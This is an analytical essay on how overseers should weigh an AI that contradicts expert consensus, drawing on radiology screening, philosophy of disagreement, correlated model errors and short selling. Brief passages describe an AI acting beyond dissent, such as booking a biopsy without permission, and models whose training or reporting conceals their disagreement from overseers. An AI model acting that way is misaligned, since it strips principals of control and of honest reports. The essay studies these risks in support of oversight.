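# How Oversight Should Treat an AI That Dissents from Expert Consensus

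## What counts as AI dissent and what overseers must decide

An AI system dissents when it reports that the answer most experts accept is wrong. In a simple medical case, the treating physician judges a patient's CT scan normal, but an AI system reports an abnormality in the same images. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, start from this case and sort other writers' advice to the physician into deferring to the AI, overruling it, or asking another physician. They think each is sometimes right but none works as a general rule, because the right response depends largely on what the physician and the AI disagree about.

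Radiologists in the German breast screening program have faced a real version of this case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists who chose to use the AI software first read each mammogram without its help on suspicious findings. If the radiologist marked the images as unsuspicious but the software rated them highly suspicious, it displayed an alert outlining the suspect region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The software showed 2,233 such alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven therefore led to the diagnosis of a cancer that a radiologist had at first passed over, though the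 second radiologist who reads every mammogram might have caught some of these without the alert.

### Principal, consensus, dissent, resolution

The *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf an AI works and who decides how far to trust it. In the screening program, the principals are the radiologist who uses the software and the clinic that chose it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the word in much the same way, for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. One AI can have several principals, and they may want different things from it.

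*Expert consensus* means the answer that most qualified people in a field accept, or a number that summarizes their views, such as a market price. One physician's reading of a scan represents the consensus only if most other specialists would read it the same way. The German program partly tests this by having two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either is suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman. An AI that contradicts a single reader has less expert opinion against it than one that contradicts the whole meeting.

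*Dissent* is a stated judgment that contradicts the consensus, made by a source that knows what the consensus is. The screening alert nearly meets this definition, since the software issues it only after the radiologist has entered a verdict. The AI must state its judgment, but it need not hold beliefs as a physician does, and Pozzi and colleagues attach a similar reservation to the word "disagreement". *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) separates a divergence in judgment, measured as the gap between two parties' probabilities for the same claim, from a difference in how the parties represent the subject. Early astronomers predicted similar positions for the planets from incompatible models, some with the earth at the center and others with the sun. An AI could likewise represent a subject in a way no expert would accept, yet not have dissented, because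 it matched the experts on every question anyone has asked.

*Resolution* is the moment when evidence settles who was right. More evidence does not always bring it closer. Oktar and colleagues give the example of two camps of astronomers who both knew that the stars look the same size all year round. One camp took this to confirm that the earth sits at the center, equally far from the stars in every season. The other thought the earth moves, and took it to show that the stars are very distant. Settling the matter required an observation for which the two models predicted different results.

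### What does not count as dissent

An AI may contradict the consensus because it doesn't know what the consensus is. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (July 2026) described asking Claude what mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial functions, before a counterexample was found. A mathematician at Anthropic had found one days earlier using Claude Fable 5. Claude answered that the premise was mistaken and that no counterexample existed, because it did not know about the new result, not because it had weighed and rejected it. Retractions cause the same problem. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model that produces confident answers that do not adequately reflect later corrections to the scientific record.

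A principal can often tell ignorance from dissent by giving the model the current expert view, with its grounds, and asking again. An ignorant model should change its answer. But a dissenting model may also change its answer merely because it learns that it is in the minority, and the principal could then mistake its dissent for ignorance.

Sometimes an AI disagrees with an expert on a question where experts have no consensus. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A fictional but well-validated AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced clinician, Dr. Parker, prefers close monitoring without treatment. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician because studies conflict. The system therefore disagrees with Dr. Parker but agrees with other competent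 doctors. A tally of how often AI beats the experts should exclude this case, whatever happens to the patient. The disagreement may also have no clear resolution, since a treatment plan, unlike a diagnosis, is hard to classify as simply accurate or inaccurate.

Refusing a task is also different from disputing a claim. An AI can decline to write a report without claiming that anything in it is false, and it can carry out a plan it thinks is mistaken. Askell and colleagues describe a user who wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude considers wrong. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then attempt the fix the user asked for. They also allow Claude to decline, like a conscientious objector, to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. Such an objection is about what Claude should help with, and it can arise even when Claude and the experts agree on every fact.

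Dissent also differs from acting against instructions. The AI in the opening case dissents if it reports an abnormality, but it goes beyond dissent if it books a biopsy without the physician's permission, even if the patient turns out to have cancer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to" but to express disagreement with its instructions through channels its principals would endorse. Their reasons mostly apply even if Claude reasons well. Claude often lacks context that a human employee would have, someone may be deceiving it in order to provoke it, and one mistake can repeat across many conversations. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models are likewise meant to follow a chain of command even in cases where some people would dislike the result. Both documents describe what the companies intend, and Askell and colleagues concede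 that training may not always achieve it.

### Three decisions for the principal

When an AI dissents, the principal has to decide how much to believe it, how to reward it for dissenting, and what to do. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. Suppose the physician gives the AI's reading a one-in-ten chance of being right. The physician then believes the scan is probably normal. A second look is still worthwhile, because missing a tumor would do far more harm than taking a few minutes of a colleague's time. Neither the low probability nor the second look settles whether the clinic, or the company that trains the software, should encourage more alerts like this one.

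On belief, much of the philosophical debate concerns *deference*, which means adopting another source's judgment in place of one's own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that a user should let a reliably superior AI replace the user's own reasons entirely. The argument for it is simple: if the AI is right more often than the user, any compromise between the two drags accuracy down. Lange rejects the view, partly because an opaque system gives few signs when it is going wrong, and because its good record may lead users to assume it has already considered what they know. Lange would have users add the AI's output to their other reasons. They should defer by default and hold back in four circumstances:

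- the claim lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider

The condition about comparable authorities matters most here. When an AI dissents from an expert consensus, comparably reliable authorities nearly always disagree with it. The exception is a field where the AI has become clearly more reliable than the experts. In other fields, under Lange's rule, the principal should not defer automatically to the AI, but the rule does not specify how far the principal should revise their own estimate.

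Physicians already seem to separate belief from action. The survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* asked respondents about a disagreement between physicians and an AI assumed to be more accurate. Only 18 of 160 would side with the AI, 29 would side with the physicians, and 108 would request a third opinion. Requesting one may be sensible, since it takes little effort and even the more accurate party is sometimes wrong. It may also reflect reluctance to trust a machine, which more likely explains the 29 who would side with the physicians. In some settings, a second look takes little time. Eisemann and colleagues recorded a median reading time of 99 seconds for mammograms in the alert category, against 30 seconds for those on which the software gave no assessment.

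Reward is whatever score or feedback makes an AI more or less likely to produce similar outputs in future. Deciding what to reward is the least intuitive of the three decisions, because the principal must often do it before anyone knows who was right. Suppose a developer rewards only the alerts that radiologists accept. Training would then make the software less likely to flag the images radiologists tend to dismiss, which are the ones the alert is for. Oktar and colleagues raised a broader concern in 2023. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, which favors answers the raters agree with. A model might then become unable to express disagreement with human judgment, and its overseers would lose their best chance of noticing that it disagrees. Oktar and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

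### How soon and how cheaply someone can check

How hard these decisions are depends heavily on how long the disagreement takes to resolve and what resources that requires. A mathematical counterexample is an easy case. Cook gives two different points that the new function sends to the same value. A reader can substitute them into the formula in a minute, and a computer can do it in well under a second. Formal proof checking took little longer, with independent verifications reported on the day of the announcement (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). A principal who receives this kind of dissent hardly needs to judge how trustworthy the AI is, because they can run the check first and reward the AI based on the result.

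A suspicious mammogram takes longer to resolve. If radiologists act on the AI's alert, further imaging or a biopsy can usually settle it, at some expense and with anxiety for women who turn out to be healthy. If they dismiss the alert, nobody orders those tests, and researchers have to wait to see whether a tumor appears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. Over that period, the system's readings picked out 25% of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result.

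Forecasts are at the far end. If an AI predicts, against the view of most economists, that a country will default within ten years, no experiment can settle the question sooner. While the outcome is still years away, the principal has to decide how much to believe the prediction, how to reward the AI and what to do. The AI will probably be obsolete by the time the outcome is known.

A test's speed is not a reliable guide to its expense or risk. Exploratory surgery gives an answer within hours but is expensive and dangerous. Waiting to see whether a shadow on a scan grows takes almost no staff time, but if the shadow is a tumor, the delay harms the patient.

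### Short selling as a comparison

Finance has unusually good records of people dissenting from consensus. The relevant practice is *short selling*, which means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back for less. Suppose a trader thinks a share trading at $100 is worth much less. The trader borrows one share through a broker and sells it immediately, but still owes the lender a share. If the price falls to $60, the trader buys a share, returns it, and keeps $40. If the price rises to $150 and the trader has to buy then, the trader loses $50.

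The trader can make at most $100, and only if the share becomes worthless, but the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. At $300, the trader is down $200. Someone who buys the share at $100 can lose at most $100. Holding the short position also costs money. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales, which the US securities regulator updated in September 2026, explains that the broker charges interest on the loan and that the short seller must pay the lender any dividend the company issues. With $3 of interest and a $2 dividend, the $40 profit shrinks to $35. The short seller must also keep collateral with the broker, and usually has to add to it if the price rises.

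This makes finance a useful place to study dissent. In medicine or economics, someone has to find out what most experts think, and people argue about the answer. In a stock market, the price shows the consensus continuously. Dissenters there also risk money, so a short position is better evidence of conviction than a remark at a conference, though they may still be wrong. An AI that contradicts the experts has no stake of its own, so any penalty for being wrong has to come from the people who train and use it. Later prices also show how each bet turned out, including the failed bets that nobody talks about.

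The comparison has limits. A share price can fall because of bad luck or a general panic, as well as because the market had overvalued the company. A trader who is right about a company may also run out of money before the price falls, as economists' models of limited arbitrage describe. Some investors sell short to hedge shares they own, as the SEC points out, so a count of short positions overstates how many traders think the price is wrong.

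## What a disagreement tells us about who is right

When an AI contradicts the experts and nobody can check the answer yet, a principal can still estimate how likely the AI is to be right. For a yes/no question, this takes three numbers: the share of such questions the experts get right (e), the share the AI gets right (a), and the share both get wrong (c).

The experts are wrong on a share 1 − e of the questions. On some of those the AI is wrong too, and because there are only two possible answers, it then agrees with the experts. Taking these cases away leaves 1 − e − c, the share of questions on which only the AI is right. In the same way, only the experts are right on a share 1 − a − c. The two sides disagree in these two situations and no others, so the chance that the AI is right, given that it disagrees, is:

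(1 − e − c) / [(1 − e − c) + (1 − a − c)]

Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the experts get wrong than on any others. Then c is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. Out of 10,000 questions, only the AI is right on 450 and only the experts are right on 950, so the AI is right in 450 of 1,400 disputes, or 32%. The table shows this case and three others, all for 10,000 questions and experts who are right on 95% of them.

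| AI's accuracy and errors | Both wrong | Only AI right | Only experts right | AI right, given a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent | 50 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 97%, independent | 15 | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 90%, many shared (c = 0.03) | 300 | 200 | 700 | 22% |
| 97%, many shared (c = 0.02) | 200 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

An AI that is right nine times out of ten can thus be wrong in most of its disputes with experts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right in a dispute because it also counts the questions on which the two sides agree. Adding another 10,000 easy questions that everyone gets right raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but it is still right in only 450 of 1,400 disputes. If both sides answered the same questions, the side with the higher score is right in most of the disputes, but the scores don't show how large that majority is. Against these experts, an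 AI with 90% accuracy could be right in anywhere from none to a third of its disputes, depending on how many questions both sides get wrong.

When the AI shares an error with the experts, it does not dissent. In the third row the experts make 500 mistakes and the AI repeats 300 of them, so a principal who relies on the AI to object will not hear about those 300. If the AI is less accurate than the experts, sharing their errors also makes its remaining dissents less credible, even though dissent from an AI trained on expert writing might seem especially telling because the AI has departed from what it learned. The shared errors account for most of the cases where the experts are wrong, so in most of the remaining disputes the AI is wrong. Shared errors make the AI's dissent more credible only when the AI is more accurate than the experts, as in the last row.

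The formula gives an average for a kind of question, and a principal who knows more about the case at hand should use that knowledge. If a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong and still disagree, so the AI is less likely to be right than the formula implies. Estimating c also requires questions whose answers are now known. Where researchers have enough of those, they can skip the formula and count how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the experts.

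### When many opinions count as few

Whether a consensus of a thousand experts is much stronger than a consensus of ten depends on how the experts reached their opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) uses the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar to argue for relying on the crowd. If the guesses scatter independently around the true number, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts it to a tenth of that of a single guess.

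If the errors are correlated, averaging guesses helps much less. By a standard result in statistics, n equally accurate guesses whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent guesses. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred guesses are equivalent to about five independent ones, and the error of their average is still almost half that of a single guess. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is five here.

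Copying is an obvious source of correlation. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and doubts that their numbers should make the guru's opinion any more credible. He makes the same point about a rumor heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Expert communities can work partly like this. If 500 physicians follow a guideline that a panel of ten wrote, their agreement is closer to ten opinions than to 500, and perhaps closer to one if the panel relied on a single trial. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. Coady seems right, because a physician who reads the guideline critically and would have objected to a bad one adds some evidence by following it.

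An AI trained on the experts' writing is in some ways another follower. If the textbooks contain a mistake, the AI will probably learn it, and its agreement then gives the principal little evidence that the experts are right. Developers can strengthen this effect when they prepare training data, because they often ask several people to label each example and keep the majority label. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that this can discard the judgment of the people who know most about the case. They cite systems that disproportionately labeled posts in African American English as toxic.

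Asking several AI systems is a limited remedy because they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

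That excuse doesn't apply to questions with settled answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. So when the best model and the vote disagreed, the best model was right more often. A principal who overruled that model whenever it dissented from the majority would have done worse than one who trusted it, although trusting it would have required knowing in advance which model was best.

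Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling AI models improves accuracy when no one can check the answers. They put yes/no questions to five openly available models, collected 25 answers per question from each model, and tried five ways of combining them, including a simple majority and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence. No method consistently beat taking a single answer. On a set of everyday factual questions, polling one of the models repeatedly raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the accuracy of the other four changed by about two points or less. That set had only 100 questions, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

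Their most striking figures should be read with care. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The exam includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the scores below chance. The forecasting questions are also weak evidence against polling, because every method scored about as well as chance, as one would expect if none of the models had useful information about the outcomes.

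The results on mathematics are harder to explain away. A model can answer a math problem with any number, so two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. Yet in one test, models converged on the same wrong answer on 53% of the problems that several of them got wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed clearly more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, although there was no right answer. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must share some habits of response. The experiment doesn't measure how much those habits contribute to mistakes on real questions.

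Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried a method for finding a minority that is right. They asked each respondent for an answer and a guess at how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Suppose 80% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The other 20% say no because they know it is Harrisburg, and they also know that most people will get it wrong. On average, people might expect 92% to say yes and 8% to say no. "No" gets more votes than predicted, so the method correctly picks it. The method needs a minority that knows the truth and anticipates the majority's mistake. The models rarely formed such a minority, and the method was no more reliable than the others.

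These five models are weaker than the best ones now available, but better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, their errors were about as correlated across providers as within one.

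Polling several models can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can select correct answers to reasoning problems better than models trained specifically to grade reasoning steps. According to its analysis, this depends mainly on whether the models make different errors. If three AI systems all conclude that the experts are wrong, the principal should check how often those three have been wrong together before counting their answers as independent evidence.

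### Meeting in the middle

Philosophers have a related debate about how you should respond when an *epistemic peer*, someone as capable and well informed as you are, reaches a different answer. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right, a position called *conciliation*. Adam Elga defends a strict version, the equal weight view, which holds that your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking about the question, of being right in such a dispute. The disagreement formula likewise gives each side a chance of one half when the two are equally accurate, whatever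 errors they share.

Lewis makes the case for conciliation with two people looking at a tree. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. The argument goes like this:

1. Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable about trees, and each has heard all the other's reasons.
2. An outsider who knows only this and their two estimates has no reason to favor either, and should settle on 60%.
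3. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, and the right estimate can't depend on which of them is making it.
4. So both should move to 60%.

The second step isn't quite right, because simple averaging can fail, as Lewis admits. Suppose someone tosses two coins, shows you one and shows a friend the other. Both are heads. Each of you reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have said zero, so once you hear each other's answers, you can both be certain. Averaging your answers would leave you at 50%. Lewis expects that a better rule would still put Adam and Beatrice roughly in the middle.

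Thomas Kelly objects to the third step. On his *total evidence view*, the right response depends on the original evidence as well as on what each party believes about it. Suppose the shape of the leaves does support an 80% chance that the tree is an oak. Then Adam read the evidence correctly, and Beatrice should move further than Adam. Splitting the difference treats good and bad reasoning alike. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects his reading of the leaves, so giving the leaves extra weight would count them twice.

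Kelly has a point about what the evidence supports, but the advice is hard to follow, because Beatrice will also think that she read the leaves correctly. The advice is most useful when someone can inspect the evidence without relying on either party, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Once anyone could check the counterexample, it hardly mattered how many mathematicians had believed the conjecture. A principal who can't assess the evidence has to judge by how reliable each side is. Kelly also accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence, so the two views nearly agree when a single dissenter faces a large and independent consensus.

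Critics also argue that conciliation undermines itself. Many epistemologists reject it, so a philosopher who conciliates should apparently conciliate with them and give up the view. Lewis concedes that the strong form of modesty is a minority position among the relevant experts, and proposes to exempt modesty from its own rule. Lewis calls this solution inelegant but notes that other theories have similar trouble when applied to themselves. The objection concerns whether conciliation is a consistent theory. It has little practical force for a principal, who can check against past disputes whether splitting the difference gives accurate estimates.

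An AI and a body of experts are seldom peers, though. Lewis would then give more weight to the more reliable side, and compares a layperson to a sundial and the experts to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing from the sundial. The comparison goes too far for an AI that is only somewhat less accurate than the experts. In the first row of the table, the principal starts with 95% confidence in the experts. That confidence rises to over 99% if the AI agrees with them and falls to 68% if it disagrees. After a disagreement, the experts are still more likely to be right, but they are more than six times as likely to be wrong as before.

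To use an AI's opinion in this way, the principal needs to know what the AI thought before it took the experts into account. Lewis gives an example in which opinions are double-counted because this information is missing. Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate of 80%. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages all three current figures and gets 60%. With Beatrice's original estimate, the average would be 53%. Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping two separate estimates, one based on your own view of the evidence and one that also allows for what others think. An AI could report both. If it reports only the second, it may appear to agree with the experts when its own analysis contradicts them.

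### Choosing between experts as a layperson

Many principals can't judge the evidence in a technical dispute and don't have error rates for both sides. Goldman asks whether a layperson in this position can still have good reason to trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each side gives for its own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
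- assessments of each side's expertise by third parties, including formal qualifications
- each side's interests and biases
- each side's track record

A layperson usually can't follow the arguments well enough to see which conclusion they support, but Goldman suggests using them indirectly. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly each expert replies, but warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can do this without knowing more. The warning applies even more to language models, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is good. A model's speed and its ability to always give an answer are therefore weak evidence that it knows more. Checking whether experts who study the model's main argument can find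 a flaw in it is more informative.

Agreement among other experts will almost by definition count against a dissenting AI, but the principal should give it less weight to the extent that the experts copied one another, as described above. An AI's benchmark scores are the closest thing it has to formal qualifications, but they measure overall accuracy and so have the weakness already discussed. As for interests, an AI doesn't draw a salary from a drug company, but its developer may profit if customers believe it outperforms doctors.

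Track records are the most promising test, because laypeople can sometimes check them without expertise. Goldman distinguishes *esoteric* statements, whose truth a layperson can't determine, from *exoteric* ones, whose truth a layperson can determine now or later. A patient can't tell whether a shadow on a scan looks malignant but can learn a year later whether there was a tumor. If the AI has contradicted radiologists many times before, the principal needs to know how those cases turned out. Even so, deciding which past cases resemble the present one takes some expertise, and critics of Goldman's approach can fairly object that laypeople need some knowledge of the field to apply the tests well.

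When an AI's dissent rests on a new argument or new data, the principal can also show it to the experts. Lewis suggests believing a contrarian claim roughly as much as we expect the experts would after seeing the evidence for it. If they change their minds, the evidence was strong, but if they have already seen it and still disagree, the contrarian has probably overrated it. This seems a reasonable default, but it assumes that the experts will give the argument a fair hearing, which depends partly on their incentives.

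### Which consensuses deserve trust

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that incentives should largely determine how much to trust a consensus. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he starts with the prices of heavily traded shares. Thousands of well-paid specialists look for mispriced shares. Anyone who finds one can make money by trading on it, and the trade pushes the price toward the correct value. No one needs permission from the people who got the price wrong. So an outsider who thinks a heavily traded share will predictably fall 5% over the next two months is much more likely to be mistaken than the market.

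Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors received no bonus if the economy did better. An outsider who spotted the error could not correct it, or even profit by shorting Japanese shares, whose prices already reflected the effects of the bad policy. So the mistake could persist even if many people knew about it. The bank's confidence in its policy was therefore weaker evidence than a market price would be, and an outsider could reasonably side with the economists who criticized it, though none of this shows that the bank was wrong. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson accepts the reasoning and adds that even insiders who agreed with the critics would have found it hard to act.

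As evidence, Yudkowsky reported that the bank changed course in 2013 and that Japan's economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked official figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. The economy grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend, and inflation mostly stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022. Barnett doesn't conclude that the old policy was right. But Yudkowsky had used Japan as a main example of an outsider knowing better than experts, and the figures don't support that. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on this case, but it now has less evidence.

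Yudkowsky doesn't expect outsiders to beat the experts often. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, suggests that a person might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. Picking the right side in an existing dispute among experts takes far less effort. Likewise, an AI that sides with a respected minority of economists is making a more modest claim than one that has arrived at a theory no economist holds, and the principal can ask the minority to check the AI's reasoning.

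Lewis disagrees with this way of thinking, mainly because finding a fault in the experts doesn't show that anyone else is better. Economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs have them too, and know less economics. Even bad incentives rarely make expertise useless. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its product works, and such evidence is easier to get if the product does work. So before trusting a dissenter, Lewis would ask what makes this dissenter more reliable than the experts.

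Yudkowsky gives reasons to lower e, the experts' accuracy in the disagreement formula, in fields where nobody gains by correcting them. If e falls from 95% to 80% while the AI's accuracy stays at 90%, and their errors are independent, the AI's chance of being right in a dispute rises from 32% to 69%. Lewis asks whether the AI's accuracy would stay at 90%. The AI may have learned from the same biased literature, and if its accuracy also falls to 80%, its chance of being right in a dispute is only 50%.

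Lewis acknowledges that modesty has a difficulty too, since someone has to decide which experts count. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful explosive was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. Picking the physicists takes some understanding of the question itself. Even an AI whose own answer is unreliable might help by pointing out that the principal has consulted the wrong field.

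Lewis also objects to citing famous mavericks who turned out to be right, because people forget the many who turned out to be wrong. Even the best contrarians Lewis knows of are like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses beat chance but usually fail. If one of these contrarians attacked a consensus, Lewis would become somewhat less confident in it and perhaps look into the matter, but would not switch sides. Lewis bases this view of contrarians on personal impressions of a few admired people, without counting their successes and failures.

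## How often short sellers and other human contrarians are right

Finance, at least, has data for testing Lewis's impression that even the best contrarians usually fail. The result depends on whether a short seller counts as right when the share price falls, when the trade makes money after costs, or when later evidence confirms what the short seller alleged about the company.

A short seller's profit often doesn't reflect whether the accusation was right. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud. GE's shares fell 11% that day, GE published a rebuttal, and the price recovered. In December 2020 GE agreed to pay $200 million to settle an SEC case over violations related to issues in Markopolos's report. *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) uses this example to show that a successful rebuttal may not stop an investigation.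 A trader who sold GE short just before the report and held on until the price recovered would have made nothing and still paid fees, even though the regulator later partly confirmed the accusation.

Most studies of short selling report a share's *abnormal return*, which is its return minus what economists would have expected given how the market moved. Suppose a trader shorts a share at $100, and over the next year it rises to $110 while the market as a whole rises 16%. The abnormal return is about −6%, so the trader was right that the share was a worse buy than most, but still lost $10 plus fees. These studies therefore show whether short sellers picked the right companies, which is easier than making money.

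### Picking the right shares and still losing money

Economists have repeatedly found that heavily shorted stocks go on to do worse than others. Kelley and Tetlock (2017), in *Retail Short Selling and Stock Prices*, tested whether this also holds for stocks shorted by private individuals, whom researchers often regard as poorly informed. They used records of nearly seven million short sales, worth $144 billion, that customers of dozens of brokers made between 2003 and 2007. Each day they sorted about 3,400 stocks by how much of the past week's trading consisted of these short sales. Over roughly the next month, the most heavily shorted group did worse than the stocks that nobody in the data had shorted. The gap was 0.68%, or about 9% a year, after adjusting for risk but before borrowing fees.

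Two earlier studies had found no such skill among private short sellers, but they had much less data. One covered only orders sent to the New York Stock Exchange, where brokers usually send private customers' orders as a last resort. The other used a single broker's records from the 1990s, with fewer than two short sales per stock per year. Kelley and Tetlock's result is more convincing, and it has a plausible explanation. Private short sellers did best with small companies, which professionals may not find worth researching, and with shares that other private investors were buying heavily. Some of them may learn useful information through their jobs, and others may recognize when fellow amateurs are too enthusiastic.

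Short sellers can be well informed in this sense and still lose money. *Short of Capital* (Gargano, Sotes-Paladino and Verwijmeren, 2022) uses daily data on the paper profits and losses of short positions in about 4,000 US stocks from 2011 to 2017. On average, 53.3% of the shorted shares were at a loss, and short sellers as a group were losing 5.1% a year on the value of their positions after fees.

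The short sellers' poor overall results are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem, because share prices rose strongly throughout the period. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, beat the return on risk-free assets by 15.7% a year on average. Some of the short sellers were also hedging, so they would have expected their short positions to lose money when prices rose. Short sellers made money on the most heavily shorted stocks, even after fees, and also on small companies.

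Gargano and colleagues also found that most of the information in short positions came from those already in profit. When all the short sellers of a stock had losses on their positions, heavy shorting didn't predict its later returns. Heavily shorted stocks with more short positions in profit later underperformed those with fewer by about 8% a year, and past returns alone don't explain the pattern. So even among dissenters who agree with one another, those who have been right so far seem to know more than the rest.

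### How often the accusations hold up

Most short sellers never say why they think a share is overpriced. *Activist* short sellers take a short position and then publish a case against the company, so others can check their claims as well as the share price.

*Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) covers 323 public short-selling campaigns by 53 hedge funds between 1996 and 2019. The target's abnormal return averaged −7% from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after, and reached about −10% by 100 days after, so the decline wasn't just a brief reaction to the accusations. Funds may time their announcements to coincide with other bad news about the company, but the drop was about 11% for campaigns announced at investment conferences, whose dates the funds didn't choose. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because the sample comes mainly from press reports, which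 may have missed campaigns that nobody found interesting.

Specific accusations seem to do better than general ones. When a fund identified a particular problem, such as a defective product or misleading accounts, the abnormal return averaged −8%, compared with −3% when it said only that the share was overpriced. An earlier version of the paper, *Active Short Selling by Hedge Funds* (2020), covered 252 campaigns and found a wider gap, with −9% for specific claims and −1% for general ones over a longer period. It concluded that specific allegations drive the whole effect. The 2023 version is more cautious, because the gap is mostly too small to rule out chance.

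Appel and Fos then looked at what happened after campaigns that made a specific allegation, ignoring the share price. They judged that later events bore out the allegation in 34% of cases, though a stricter reader would arrive at a lower figure. In 2012, for example, the investor Bill Ackman called Herbalife, which sells nutrition products, a "pyramid scheme." Herbalife later paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled consumers, but the Federal Trade Commission did not use Ackman's term. Appel and Fos counted this as a success. They also counted a campaign against a chain of emergency rooms, Adeptus Health, because its chief executive lost his job and the company went bankrupt, although neither event proves that the short seller's reasons were correct.

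Allegations that someone could have checked at the time, for example by looking at the company's internal books, were about two-thirds more likely to succeed than those that only later events could settle. By my arithmetic, roughly half of the checkable allegations succeeded, compared with three in ten of the rest. Only 23% of campaigns made a checkable allegation.

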